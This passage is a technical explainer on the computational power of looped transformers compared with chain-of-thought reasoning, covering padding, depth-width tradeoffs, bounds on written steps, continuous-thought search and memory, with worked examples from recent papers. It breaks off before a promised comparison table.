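The loop count in the first row follows from the fact that every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the size. A solver can cut the syntax tree there, check the pieces at the same time and repeat. But the tree isn't known in advance, so the solver has to consider every possible piece. Cutting out one piece leaves a hole in the other, and it takes four numbers to describe a piece with a hole, two for its ends and two for the ends of the hole. That makes about N^4 possible pieces. Each can be cut further in about N^2 ways, which gives about N^6 combinations.

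In an unambiguous language, each string has at most one syntax tree. Jerad and colleagues use this to build the tree up from short stretches of the string. Each round of the outer loop runs an inner loop that follows chains of grammar rules. This nesting increases the number of loops from log N to log² N but reduces the padding to N^3. For a string of 100 symbols, ignoring constant factors, the model would need about 49 loops over 10^6 tokens instead of seven over 10^12, so the version with more loops is the better choice. Linear grammars, whose rules each contain at most one symbol that can be expanded further, need only the inner loop.

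Some tasks need no padding. For example, a looped transformer can evaluate a Boolean formula written in postfix notation, where each operator follows its arguments, in a logarithmic number of loops, because every operator can store its result in its own position. But there is no known general method for finding the least padding a task needs. Svete and colleagues list this as an open problem, as do Merrill and Sabharwal.

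### Padding or a wider model

A developer could instead enlarge the hidden states. Unlike padding, this requires larger weight matrices, so if the width has to grow with the input, each width needs a separate model.

Extra width also can't replace depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC^0 if its width or padding grows only polynomially and a simple program can generate its weights. Unless TC^0 equals NC^1, such a transformer can't recognize the hardest regular languages on inputs of every length, whatever its polynomial width.

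Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, seem to show the opposite. They give the model one token per vertex, containing that vertex's row of the adjacency matrix. Two attention layers with width proportional to n can tell a single cycle of n vertices from two cycles of n/2. The model gathers all n edges into one token, where the feed-forward network solves the problem. For general graphs, they sketch a similar method that randomly compresses the graph to fit into slightly more than linear width and succeeds with high probability.

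The two results assume different feed-forward networks. Merrill and Sabharwal's has one hidden layer, while Yehudai and colleagues let theirs compute any function of a token's vector. Under the usual conjectures, the feed-forward network that solves connectivity in Yehudai and colleagues' construction must get deeper as the graph grows. The number of transformer layers therefore doesn't include the sequential work done inside that network.

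Their results do support widening for small graphs. They note that many common graph datasets, including molecular ones, average fewer than 40 vertices per graph, well below the width of most models. In experiments that held the parameter count fixed, shallow and wide models matched the accuracy of deep ones on some tasks and were much faster to train and run. Narrow models, however, seem to need depth. If the width grows more slowly than n^(1−ε) for some positive ε, telling one cycle from two takes on the order of log n layers, assuming a standard conjecture about distributed computing.

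### Depth and width in trained models

Merrill and Sabharwal's permutation experiment is the most detailed test of the logarithmic rule. Each symbol is one of the 60 permutations of five items that an even number of swaps can produce, a set called A5. At every position, the model has to output the product of all the permutations so far. The models were deep and did not loop.

The training sequences were up to 1,024 long according to the main text, but only up to 128 or 512 according to the appendix. The models failed to learn when trained directly on long sequences. They learned only when training started with two permutations and doubled the length in stages. One series kept the width at 512 and varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers, and another kept six layers and varied the width from 128 to 1,024.

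Alongside the line for depth, 4.8·log2 n − 15.8, Merrill and Sabharwal fitted one for width, where n is again the longest prefix that the best model handled:

n = 7.2·log2(width) − 41.7 (r² = 0.98)

Doubling the width therefore adds only about seven tokens. The model with 24 layers of width 512 reaches 310 tokens, while the one with six layers of width 1,024 reaches 30. The comparison is fair because the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width, so both models have about the same number in total. For the six-layer model to reach 310 tokens, its width would have to be around 2^49.

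The fitted depth line has roughly the same slope as the construction, so the formula 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 is a good guide to how depth should grow with input length. But the trained models needed far fewer layers than the formula gives at these lengths. With 24 layers, the formula guarantees only 16 tokens. With 32 layers, it guarantees 64, as in the table above, while extending the fitted line gives about 1,000.

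The evidence for depth is stronger than the evidence for exponential width. With only four widths covering a factor of eight, exponential growth is hard to tell from a steep polynomial, although the theorem independently makes a polynomial unlikely. The depth line has a smaller weakness, a slight bias towards the deepest models, because Merrill and Sabharwal kept the best run at each depth but ran 24 layers eight times and several other depths only three times.

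### Learning to join paths

Whether a model learns reachability in training depends on which graphs it sees. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies undirected graphs, using one token per vertex and a hidden state wider than the number of vertices. In this setup, each attention layer can join three stretches of path instead of two, so L layers can connect vertices up to 3^L edges apart. The paper proves that this limit is exact for a simplified transformer with nonnegative weights. Trained versions with two and three layers were reliable only up to the predicted distances of 9 and 27.

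Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 vertices were almost perfect on new random graphs. On graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, they got almost none entirely right, even though no distance in these graphs exceeds 9. They had learned a shortcut, judging two vertices connected if both had many neighbours. In the analysis of the simplified model, training on graphs with distances above 3^L reinforces this shortcut, because the model cannot solve them properly. When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs from the training data, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the real algorithm. Developers should therefore make sure the number of layers or loops used in training covers the longest paths in the training graphs.

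These models did not loop either. Jerad and colleagues trained small looped transformers, with on the order of log N loops, on six formal languages. The largest gain was on Boolean formulas in postfix notation, where the best accuracy in five runs rose from 67% to 75%. On formulas in the usual notation, the best accuracy fell from 80% to 78% without padding and rose to 81% with it. The theory predicts the postfix gain, but 75% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is far from the exact algorithm that is possible in theory.

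Yang, Huang and colleagues (*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, 2026) came closer with a looped block with no softmax, residual connection or feed-forward network. They trained it with three loops on graphs made of four-vertex paths. When run for six loops with unchanged weights, it labelled every pair of vertices correctly in a graph made of two 16-vertex paths. It missed connections when run for too few loops and marked unconnected pairs as connected when run for too many.

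The hidden state of this block has a simple form. Let P be a matrix that spreads information from each vertex to its neighbours, and let E be the matrix in which all N vertices are equally connected, with every entry equal to 1/N. After t loops, the state is

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E).

Each loop triples the number of spreading steps, but information has still not spread completely by the end of the training loops. Yang and colleagues proved that training compensates by setting γ slightly below 1. Further loops would do no harm if γ were exactly 1, but the exponent also roughly triples with each loop, so the small shortfall eventually moves the whole state towards E, where every vertex looks connected to every other.

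Their analysis also shows why a trained model can need more loops than expressive power alone requires. Three loops give 27 spreading steps, more than enough to cover the 15 edges between the ends of a 16-vertex path. But the block reports a connection only when enough information has arrived, and information spreads slowly along a path. With the cutoff at one half, their formula guarantees correct answers for such a path only above about 5.5 loops, which matches the six in the experiment. In further tests on random graphs of 128 vertices, models trained with more loops gave correct answers over a wider range of loop counts.

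## How many written steps the same tasks need

A looped transformer can track 1,024 shuffles of five cups in ten rounds. A chain-of-thought that records the arrangement after every shuffle takes about a thousand tokens. For long lists of shuffles, the chain probably can't be shortened to match the number of rounds, because a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of shuffles adds nothing to what a transformer can do in a single pass.

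### Chains of logarithmic length

Li and colleagues proved this limit by counting transcripts. Suppose a model writes only 0s and 1s and always picks the most likely token. Ten written steps then have 2^10 = 1,024 possible transcripts. For a vocabulary of V tokens and c·log2 n written steps, the number is

V^(c·log2 n) = n^(c·log2 V),

which is polynomial in n as long as V and c do not grow with n.

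A circuit can test all these transcripts at once. For each one, it simulates the transformer on the input followed by the transcript and computes which token the model would write after every prefix. These computations can run in parallel because the whole transcript is already available. Only the transcript that the model would write matches at every position, and the circuit outputs that transcript's answer. Every stage has constant depth, so the problem is in TC^0. For a model with constant precision, the same argument gives AC^0.

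Such a circuit would be impractically large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and ten written steps, it would need about 10^47 copies of the transformer. But that number still grows polynomially with n, which is enough for membership in TC^0. An earlier bound, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, was looser and allowed any problem solvable with O(log n) bits of memory, but the paper identified no concrete problem for which a logarithmic chain would help.

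The counting argument fails for loops because too much information passes from one loop to the next. Even if each of 1,024 positions carries only one bit, there are 2^1,024 possible states after the first loop, too many for a circuit of polynomial size to check.

### Chains of polylogarithmic length

Xu and Sato extended the limit to longer chains by dividing them into blocks of log n tokens. A chain of (log n)^k tokens contains (log n)^(k−1) blocks. One constant-depth circuit can compute each block from the input and earlier tokens. Stacking these circuits gives a depth on the order of (log n)^(k−1), so such a chain can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). For an input of about a million bits, where log n is 20, a chain of 400 tokens becomes a stack of 20 circuits.

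Looped transformers don't lose this factor of log n, because order (log n)^k loops are enough to solve every problem in TC^k. Xu and Sato used this to prove that if TC^(k−1) differs from TC^k, looped transformers with order (log n)^k loops can solve strictly more problems than chain-of-thought models with order (log n)^k written steps. Both models may have hidden states of polynomial width and order log n bits of precision. In another version, the looped model has only constant precision and can still solve strictly more problems, provided TC^(k−1) differs from NC^k. NC^k circuits have the same depth as TC^k circuits, but each gate has only two inputs.

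This advantage is limited. Under the usual conjectures, order log n written steps are too few for the cup problem or graph reachability. But the theorem does not rule out (log n)^2 steps, because the upper bound for chains of that length is TC^1, which contains both problems. The known chains are far longer, and another result of Li and colleagues may explain why. With wide hidden states, T written steps have the power of a circuit with about T gates, each of which can compute any TC^0 function but outputs only one bit. Each written step passes on only one token, whereas a layer of an ordinary circuit can pass on thousands of bits.

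The advantage also disappears when both methods are allowed a polynomial number of steps, because loops and written steps can then solve the same problems.

### Chains of polynomial length

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates in T written steps, one gate per token. The model needs only constant precision and hidden states of O(log n) numbers. Linearly many steps are therefore enough for every regular language, including the cup problem. Polynomially many steps are enough for P/poly, the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a separate circuit allowed for each input length.

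*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* uses one model for all input lengths and obtains exactly the class P. Its construction simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves a head along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each written step records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The tape's current contents are not written out, so the model must compute which symbol is under the head. As Kolaitis and Sengupta describe it, the model adds up the earlier moves to find the head's position, finds the last step when the head was there, and looks up the symbol written at that step.

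Finding that step requires an exact comparison of whole numbers, which is awkward because attention computes averages. A head position of 3 appears as 3/5 at the fifth step and as 3/9 at the ninth. The model solves this with layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. For a head position x at step i, it normalizes

(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i).

At both steps this gives (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20, because the rescaling cancels the 5 and the 9. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the positions are equal and less than 1 otherwise.

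Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in order t steps, and CoT(t) those that a transformer can solve in order t written steps. Apart from logarithmic factors in the upper bound, the paper shows that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The squares come from attention, since every new token can attend to all earlier ones. If t is polynomial, both ends of the formula are polynomial time, so the chains solve exactly P. Polynomially many loops can't go beyond P, because running them also takes polynomial time, and they can reach it by imitating a written chain.

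The same formula limits linear-length chains of thought. If they could recognize every context-free language, a parsing algorithm could run in roughly quadratic time, faster than any known. Looped transformers need only logarithmically many loops for these languages, given enough padding.

### Lower bounds for particular tasks

The bounds so far rely on unproven conjectures when applied to a particular task. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by simplifying the transformer. In its model, each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score. The numbers of layers and heads stay constant, but the hidden states can be as wide as necessary and the feed-forward networks can compute any function.

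| Task | Written steps needed | Shortest known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | at least order N | order N: the parity of each prefix |
| Middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers | at least order N | order N log N: multiplication by Fourier transform |
| Median of N numbers | at least order N | order N: the smaller half of the numbers, in order |
| Reachability with E edges and V vertices | at least order E log V | order E log V: a breadth-first search |
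| Any regular language outside AC^0, such as the cup problem | at least order N | order N: the machine's state after each symbol |

The factor log V in the reachability row comes from writing each vertex's name in binary. The multiplication chain produces the entire product in far fewer steps than the method taught in school, which takes on the order of N^2.

The proof that parity needs a long chain must account for how the whole input influences which position a head attends to. It isn't enough that parity depends on every bit and each head attends to only one position. The same is true of checking whether all N bits are 1, and a single head can do that without any chain by attending to a 0 if there is one.

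Amiri and colleagues do this by fixing part of the input. They show that one can choose values for a small fraction of the bits so that each hidden state depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with N. Fixing a constant number of further bits then determines a written token. If the chain is much shorter than the input, one can determine every token and still leave most of the input free. The answer is then the same whatever the free bits are. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any free bit changes the answer, but possible for the all-ones task, because a single 0 settles the answer.

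It is less clear whether these bounds apply to real transformers. Parity is in TC^0, and a transformer with ordinary attention can in principle compute it without writing any steps. Amiri and colleagues argue that hard attention is still a good guide to what models learn, because it is hard to train models on functions whose answer changes when almost any single bit changes. They leave open whether a more realistic model could solve these tasks with short chains that it can also learn through training.

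In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, transformers still learned parity when the training chains contained only every second or third prefix, but not when the chains were much shorter. Replacing the chain with dots helped little. In the hard-attention model, a chain of dots for parity would have to be longer than any polynomial in N.

Linear bounds still allow constant-factor savings, which can be large in practice. A 32-layer model with ordinary attention is deep enough to combine 64 shuffles in one pass, so it should be able to write one token for about every 64 shuffles. The chain for 1,024 shuffles would then have about 16 tokens instead of about a thousand. Doubling the number of shuffles would still double the length of the chain, whereas a looped model would need only one more round.

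Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, derive linear lower bounds from a different simplification. They cut the sequence at an arbitrary point and let only a fixed number of summary bits and attended tokens cross from left to right. Under this limit, deciding whether most of n bits are ones takes at least order n written steps, and reachability takes at least order E. Parity needs no chain, because one bit can summarize the left side.

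The bounds for parity and majority depend heavily on how one models attention. Parity is hard in one model and easy in the other, while majority is easy for a transformer that can average n numbers precisely. Reachability needs a long chain in both models, which makes its bound the most convincing of the three.

Tomlinson and colleagues also measured how many tokens GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, generated on majority, reachability and a third task, finding matching numbers. The count grew roughly linearly with input size, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Accuracy fell substantially when the reasoning budget was too small. These results fit the theory, but the way a model usually solves a task needn't be the shortest.

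The linear bound does not apply to some tasks. If every item in a list points to exactly one other, a model that has to follow a few of these pointers can write one token per pointer and ignore the rest of the list. The length of the chain then depends on the number of pointers followed, not on the size of the input.

### Reachability by three methods

A written breadth-first search starts at one vertex, lists its neighbours, then lists their neighbours, and so on. In the worst case it has to write down nearly every edge. If each vertex has its own token, this takes on the order of E written steps.

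Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, showed that continuous thoughts can expand all the branches at once. These are the vectors that Coconut appends to the input in place of tokens. In their construction, each vertex v has a vector u_v of length 1, and the vectors of different vertices are at right angles. If V_c is the set of vertices that the start can reach in at most c steps, the thought after c steps is

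t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · (sum of u_v over all v in V_c).

Zhu and colleagues call this a superposition. Suppose edges lead from r to a and b, from a to c, and from b to d. The first thought is (r + a + b)/√3 and the second is (r + a + b + c + d)/√5, where each letter stands for that vertex's vector. The dot product of the second thought with c's vector is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The dot product with the vector of a vertex that r can't reach is zero.

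Two layers are enough to produce the next thought. The first layer copies each edge's endpoints to a marker that follows the edge in the input. In the second, the current thought attends to every edge whose starting vertex it contains and adds the vertices at the other ends. The feed-forward network then removes weak signals and gives the remaining vertices equal weight. After D steps, where D is the largest distance in the graph, the thought contains every reachable vertex, and the model compares it with two candidate answers.

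Loops are even faster on long paths because each round doubles the length of the paths found so far. The table compares the three methods on a path and on a binary tree in which every vertex above the bottom level has two children. The search starts at the beginning of the path or the top of the tree.

| Graph | Edges in a full written search | Continuous thoughts | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of 1,025 vertices | 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
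| Binary tree of 1,023 vertices | 1,022 | 9 | 4 |

The loop counts assume that the developer knows the greatest distance in the graph. If the developer doesn't know it, the counts are 11 and 10. Continuous thoughts save no steps on the path, where there is only one branch to follow, but they save many on the tree.

Continuous thoughts also need much less workspace than loops. For the tree, the loop construction uses about a billion padding tokens, while the continuous-thought model needs hidden states of a little over 3,000 numbers and adds one position per step. The loop is faster because doubling stores which vertices can be reached from every vertex, while a continuous thought stores only which ones can be reached from the start. Xu and Sato proved that continuous thoughts with polynomially wide hidden states can also solve every problem in TC^k in order (log n)^k steps, so a much wider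 thought could use the faster method too.

Zhu and colleagues compare their D steps with the best earlier result they cite, which uses on the order of n^2 written steps for a graph of n vertices. This exaggerates the gap for sparse graphs such as the binary tree, where n^2 is about a million but E log V is about 10,000. They also leave open how many written steps are necessary. Amiri and colleagues prove a bound on this number for hard-attention transformers, a simplified model, but there is no comparable bound for ordinary transformers.

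### Do trained models search in superposition?

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on logic questions that amount to reachability over three or four hops, with two possible answers. It was almost always right with continuous thoughts, but only about 75% accurate with written steps. A 12-layer version with written steps got 83%. But those written chains followed only the path to the answer, so the model had to choose the right branch without exploring the others. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to write out a full search on random graphs of 5 to 35 vertices, the models reached perfect accuracy. The poor result for written steps was therefore probably due more to what the chains contained than to writing itself.

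The continuous thoughts resembled the superposition in the construction. At the first step, edges that started from reachable vertices received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth step, these scores were 0.29 and 0.12, while edges on the correct path still averaged 2.23. The trained model thus ran a search that increasingly favoured the correct branch.

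Models that start from ordinary language training seem to behave differently. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) fine-tuned four language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters to use continuous thoughts on similar questions. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In the GPT-2 model they examined closely, the final answer was already dominant at the first thought, which suggests that the model computed it in a single pass and then copied it into later thoughts.

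In a two-layer model trained from scratch, removing the thoughts cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Wider hidden states helped such models much more than extra layers did, which makes sense if a thought has to hold many vertices at once. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary language training works against superposition because it teaches a model to settle on one token in its last layers.

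Long continuous chains are also harder to train. Training on written chains can process all the steps in parallel, because the training text supplies every token. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) points out that with continuous thoughts, the error signal has to travel back through each thought in turn. That paper trains continuous thoughts to solve graph reachability using only the final answers, by starting with easy graphs and moving to harder ones.

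Trained loops don't always achieve their theoretical savings either. The main model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* was trained on reachability questions of one to five hops and needed about N loops for an N-hop question. With enough loops, it was perfect up to eight hops but no better than chance at ten. It had apparently learned to advance one hop per loop, so it needed about as many sequential steps as a model using continuous thoughts would.

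## Tasks with no known parallel shortcut

The cup problem and graph reachability need few loops because a solver can combine later steps before it knows the results of earlier ones. No one knows a general way to do this for P-complete tasks such as circuit evaluation.

A table can describe a section of a circuit completely, but the table may be too large to use. If w bits pass into the section from earlier gates, the table needs one row for each combination of those bits, or 2^w rows, which is 8 for three bits and about 10^30 for 100 bits. Two such tables combine into one, just as two shuffles do, so a deep circuit has a shortcut if it is narrow enough to keep the tables small. The hard circuits are deep and also keep many intermediate values in use.

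Unless NC equals P, the number of loops needed to handle every circuit must grow faster than any fixed power of log n, and so must the number of written steps. In the known methods, both grow polynomially. This does not rule out a method that takes √n loops, for example. The difference between polylogarithmic and polynomial growth also matters little for short inputs. For n = 1,024, (log n)^3 is 1,000, almost the same as n.

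The number of loops and the number of chain-of-thought tokens can also differ a great deal on the same circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit evaluator computes one level of gates per loop, while the standard chain-of-thought writes one gate per token. A circuit with 10,000 gates in 100 levels of 100 therefore takes 100 loops or 10,000 tokens. If every gate depends on the one before it, both counts are 10,000. A developer with a P-complete task can estimate the saving by dividing the number of gates by the number of levels in typical instances. If the result is close to one, looping saves almost no sequential passes.

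### Imitating written steps with loops

A looped model can copy chain-of-thought even when a task has nothing to compute in parallel. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, proved that for any transformer that writes m tokens, choosing the most likely one each time, some looped transformer gives the same output after m loops. The looped transformer's block has a constant number of layers and attention heads more than the original, and each hidden state grows by on the order of log(n + m) numbers for an input of n tokens.

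The looped model receives the n input tokens followed by m dummy tokens, one for each token that the original model would write. Besides its ordinary hidden state, each position stores its own number, the number of its left neighbour, and a counter that goes up by one with every loop. Loop t has four stages:

- The original layers process every position. The hidden state at position n + t − 1 now determines the next token.
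- Feed-forward layers find the token with the highest score and replace the hidden state with that token's vector.
- An attention head copies each result one position to the right, so the new token's vector arrives at position n + t.
- More feed-forward layers compare each position's number with the counter. Positions before n + t return to their state at the start of the loop, and the others keep their new state.

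The second stage does inside the network what a language model normally does outside it. Suppose the model stores its scores x_1, x_2, … as multiples of 2^(−b), and let relu(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes, for each token i,

g_i = 2^b · relu( 2^(−b) − sum of relu(x_j − x_i) over all j ≠ i ).

Suppose three tokens have scores 0.5, 2 and 1.25, and b = 2. No score exceeds 2, so the sum for the second token is 0 and g is 4 · 0.25 = 1. For the third token the sum is 0.75, which is more than 0.25, so g is 0. The first token's g is also 0. The network multiplies each token's vector by its g and adds the results, which leaves only the second token's vector. The first layer would receive the same vector if the model wrote the token and read it back.

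The formula fails if two tokens tie for the highest score, so the proof assumes a single winner. The proof also needs a layer whose width is proportional to the square of the vocabulary size, or about 2.5 billion units for a 50,000-token vocabulary. This width doesn't grow with the input length, so it doesn't affect the theorem, but it is too large to be practical.

As an example, take a circuit with input bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, and three gates. Gate A is the AND of the first two bits, gate B is the OR of gate A and the third bit, and gate C is the AND of gate B and the fourth bit. To keep the example short, assume that the weights already contain the circuit's connections, so the input has only four tokens. Chain-of-thought writes 0, 1, 1. The looped model produces the same values at three dummy positions:

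| | Positions 1–4 | Position 5 (gate A) | Position 6 (gate B) | Position 7 (gate C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 0 1 1 | dummy | dummy | dummy |
| After loop 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 0 | meaningless | meaningless |
| After loop 2 | 1 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | meaningless |
| After loop 3 | 1 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The meaningless values don't affect the final result. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a wrong value at position 7 can't affect position 6, and a later loop overwrites the wrong value. The hardware computes every update in each loop, but only one of them matters.

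A looped model that imitates chain-of-thought needs m loops for m written steps, so it saves no sequential passes, and it does far more arithmetic. For a question of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 1,000, chain-of-thought with a cache processes about 2,000 positions in total. The looped model processes 2,000 positions in each of 1,000 loops, or two million. Nearly all of this repeats earlier work, because the finished positions no longer change. Storing the keys and values of finished positions and skipping the dummies that aren't yet due would turn the procedure into ordinary chain-of-thought.

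The theorem is therefore useful mainly for comparing what the two methods can compute. A looped transformer can solve in m loops any task that a deterministic chain-of-thought can solve in m steps. Xu and Sato point out that the proof doesn't cover models that sample their tokens at random.

### Why loops can seem both stronger and weaker

Xu and Sato write that looped transformers "subsume" deterministic chain-of-thought, while Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that looping and padding "are not as powerful as CoT". Both claims are right because they cover models with different numbers of loops.

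Xu and Sato find that loops always do at least as well as the same number of chain-of-thought steps. Merrill and Sabharwal instead compare polylogarithmically many loops, which can solve the problems in NC, with polynomially many chain-of-thought steps, which can solve those in P. They limit the number of loops to keep the computation parallel, an advantage that a model loses if it runs thousands of loops one after another.

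Both comparisons also assume the loops have enough room to store their results. According to *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), a looped transformer with only polylogarithmic persistent memory can't solve P-complete tasks, even with polynomially many loops, assuming some problems in P need more memory than that.

The number of passes matters in the same way for masked diffusion models, which start with a fully masked text and fill in many positions at each step. In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Svete and Sabharwal (2025) proved that these models are equivalent to looped transformers with polynomial padding when numbers have constant precision and hidden states have logarithmic width. A constant number of steps gives them no more power than a standard transformer, while a polylogarithmic number lets them solve exactly the problems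 in NC. With enough steps, they can also carry out a chain-of-thought.

By contrast, Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion models cannot solve inherently serial problems, even though they work in steps. The conclusions probably differ because Svete and Sabharwal let the model choose which positions to fill in next, so it can start with the easy parts of a problem. They also show that if a model fills in positions in random order and still predicts each one perfectly, it must be able to predict the final answer directly from the question, so further steps add nothing.

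### Several loops for each written token

A model can also combine the two methods by running several loops before it writes each token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs such a model and shows how the number of loops affects the length of the chain. Only the newest position goes through the loops, while earlier positions stay in the cache. This avoids the repeated work in Saunshi and colleagues' construction.

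The model simulates a Turing machine that runs for t steps and uses s cells of tape. Let L be the number of loops per token, and let k be a whole number that the designer fixes in advance. The construction needs

- a context window of order s/L, which is how many positions attention can look back over,
- order t · s^(1/k) / L written tokens, and
- 8k attention heads for each tape of the machine.

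L can be at most on the order of s^(1/k). A larger k therefore reduces the total work but also lowers the limit on L.

Take a machine that runs for a million steps on 10,000 cells, with k = 2, so that s^(1/k) is 100. Ignoring constant factors, the costs are:

| Loops per token | Context window | Written tokens | Loops in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 million | 100 million |
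| 100 | 100 | 1 million | 100 million |

Using more loops per token shortens the text and the window by the same factor, but it doesn't change the number of sequential passes or shrink the cache. With 100 loops per token, the window has 100 positions, each with 100 sets of stored values, so the cache still holds 10,000 sets.

The savings in tokens are smaller than they look. All three versions need 100 million passes to simulate a machine that runs for only a million steps, because the construction first translates the Turing machine into a slower type of machine. At 100 loops per token, the maximum here, the model writes about one token for each step of the original machine. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* showed that a chain-of-thought model that can attend to its entire history does as well without loops. The loops in this construction thus offset the extra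 tokens that a short window would require, without making the chain shorter than the computation it simulates.

### How the cache keeps the loops in step

The slower machine stores its data in queues. At every step, it removes the symbol at the front of each queue and adds a new one at the back. Because the queues have a fixed length, every symbol comes out the same number of steps after it enters. An attention head can therefore retrieve it by attending to the position a fixed distance back, which suits a transformer with a short window.

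Each loop has its own cache, and a position can read only what earlier positions stored in the same loop. The designer must therefore ensure that each symbol is in the right loop's cache when the machine needs it.

Zhou and Lu illustrate this with one queue of seven symbols and three loops per token. Number the symbols in the order in which they enter the queue, starting from 0. Step m then reads symbol m − 6 and adds symbol m + 1. The caches contain:

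| Position | First loop | Second loop | Third loop | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (loaded in advance) | symbol 3 | symbol 4 | symbol 5 | symbol 6 |
| 2 | symbol 6 | symbol 7 | symbol 8 | symbol 9 |
| 3 | symbol 9 | symbol 10 | symbol 11 | symbol 12 |

At position 3, the model carries out steps 9, 10 and 11:

- In the first loop, it stores symbol 9, which came from the last token. It reads symbol 3 from position 1 and computes symbol 10.
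- In the second loop, it stores symbol 10, reads symbol 4 and computes symbol 11.
- In the third loop, it stores symbol 11, reads symbol 5 and computes symbol 12, which it writes as the next token along with the machine's state.

Symbols 10 and 11 never appear in the text. Every read goes back two positions in the same loop, because each symbol stays in the queue for six steps and each position covers three. This works only if the queue length is one more than a multiple of L. With a queue of eight, step 9 would have to read symbol 2, which is in the third loop's cache at position 0, where the first loop can't read it. Zhou and Lu therefore round the queue lengths up to suitable values, which increases the resources needed by only a constant factor.

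The loops all use the same weights, and neither the number of weights nor their precision grows with the input or with L. The result also holds for softmax attention, under certain assumptions about rounding. The head gives the correct position a score 256 higher than any other, and in 32-bit arithmetic e^(−256) rounds to zero, so the other positions get no attention.

### What the construction leaves open

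The largest gap concerns the start of the computation. Before the model writes its first token, the cache must contain the right values for every loop at all earlier positions in the window (symbols 0 to 5 in the example). Zhou and Lu assume that these values have been loaded and leave the work of loading them out of their bounds. They do not prove that a model could produce the values by reading a prompt in the normal way. For a short input and a long computation, the extra work might be small, but a working system would still need a way to load the values.

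Zhou and Lu trained no models, and they suggest that this kind of computation may be hard to learn. Ordinary language-model training compares each predicted token with the next token in the text, so with 100 loops per token it would directly check only every hundredth state of the machine. Because the written tokens are codes for machine states, the construction doesn't show that a model could shorten reasoning in ordinary language in the same way.

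### Chain length and serial work

The construction proves that the length of a written chain does not always reflect how much sequential computation a model has done. In the example with a million-step machine, one model writes a million tokens and another writes 100 million, yet both run the same number of passes. For a fixed design, a better measure is the number of tokens times the loops per token. A comparison between a looped and an ordinary model should also count the layers in each pass. Ten tokens from a model that runs an 8-layer block four times per token involve as much sequential depth as ten tokens from an ordinary 32-layer model.

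A model with a small, fixed number of loops still needs chain-of-thought tokens for long serial tasks. Four loops of eight layers, for example, apply 32 layers whatever the length of the input, so a single pass can solve only problems in TC^0.

Suppose a circuit has 1,000 levels of 100 gates, and each gate takes inputs only from the previous level. A model that computes one level per loop and always runs eight loops reaches level 8 in one pass. To continue, it must write out the 100 values at that level and resume from them. If its hidden states are wide enough to recompute eight levels for each token, it needs 125 rounds of 100 tokens, or 12,500 tokens. A model that writes out every gate's value needs 100,000. Looping makes the chain of thought eight times shorter, but its length still grows in proportion to the circuit's depth.

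A developer could instead run more loops than the model used in training, but this is risky. When the looped block that Yang and colleagues trained on graphs ran for too long, it began to mark unconnected vertices as connected. For long serial tasks, it is safer to train the model to write intermediate results and use the loops to do more work between them.

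## Where intermediate results are stored

A model can have enough loops or written steps for a task but lack space to store the intermediate results. Developers therefore also need to check how many results the model must hold at once and whether it has space for them.

A solver can hold far fewer results at once than it computes in total. Computing the edit distance between two 1,000-character strings takes a million table cells, but a solver that fills the table row by row needs to store only the previous row and the finished part of the current one. That is about 1,000 ten-bit numbers, or 10,000 bits.

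The amount of memory needed also depends on the method. A solver that follows five cups through 1,024 shuffles one at a time has to store only the current arrangement, which takes 7 bits. The balanced tree finishes in ten rounds, but after the first round it has to store 512 partial products, which take 3,584 bits, or 512 times as much memory.

### Three designs, counted in bits

In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, Haozhou Zhang compares designs by their persistent memory, the changeable bits a model carries from one loop or written step to the next. This excludes the weights, the input (which the model can always reread), and anything the model recomputes within a step.

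A compressed loop stores intermediate results in only s slots, each a vector of d numbers at p bits per number. The slots attend to the input in every loop, but the contents of the input positions don't change. An ordinary looped transformer stores intermediate results in a vector at each of its n positions, and a chain-of-thought stores them in the l tokens it has written. The table uses n = 1,000, d = 64, p = 16, s = 8, l = 1,000, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

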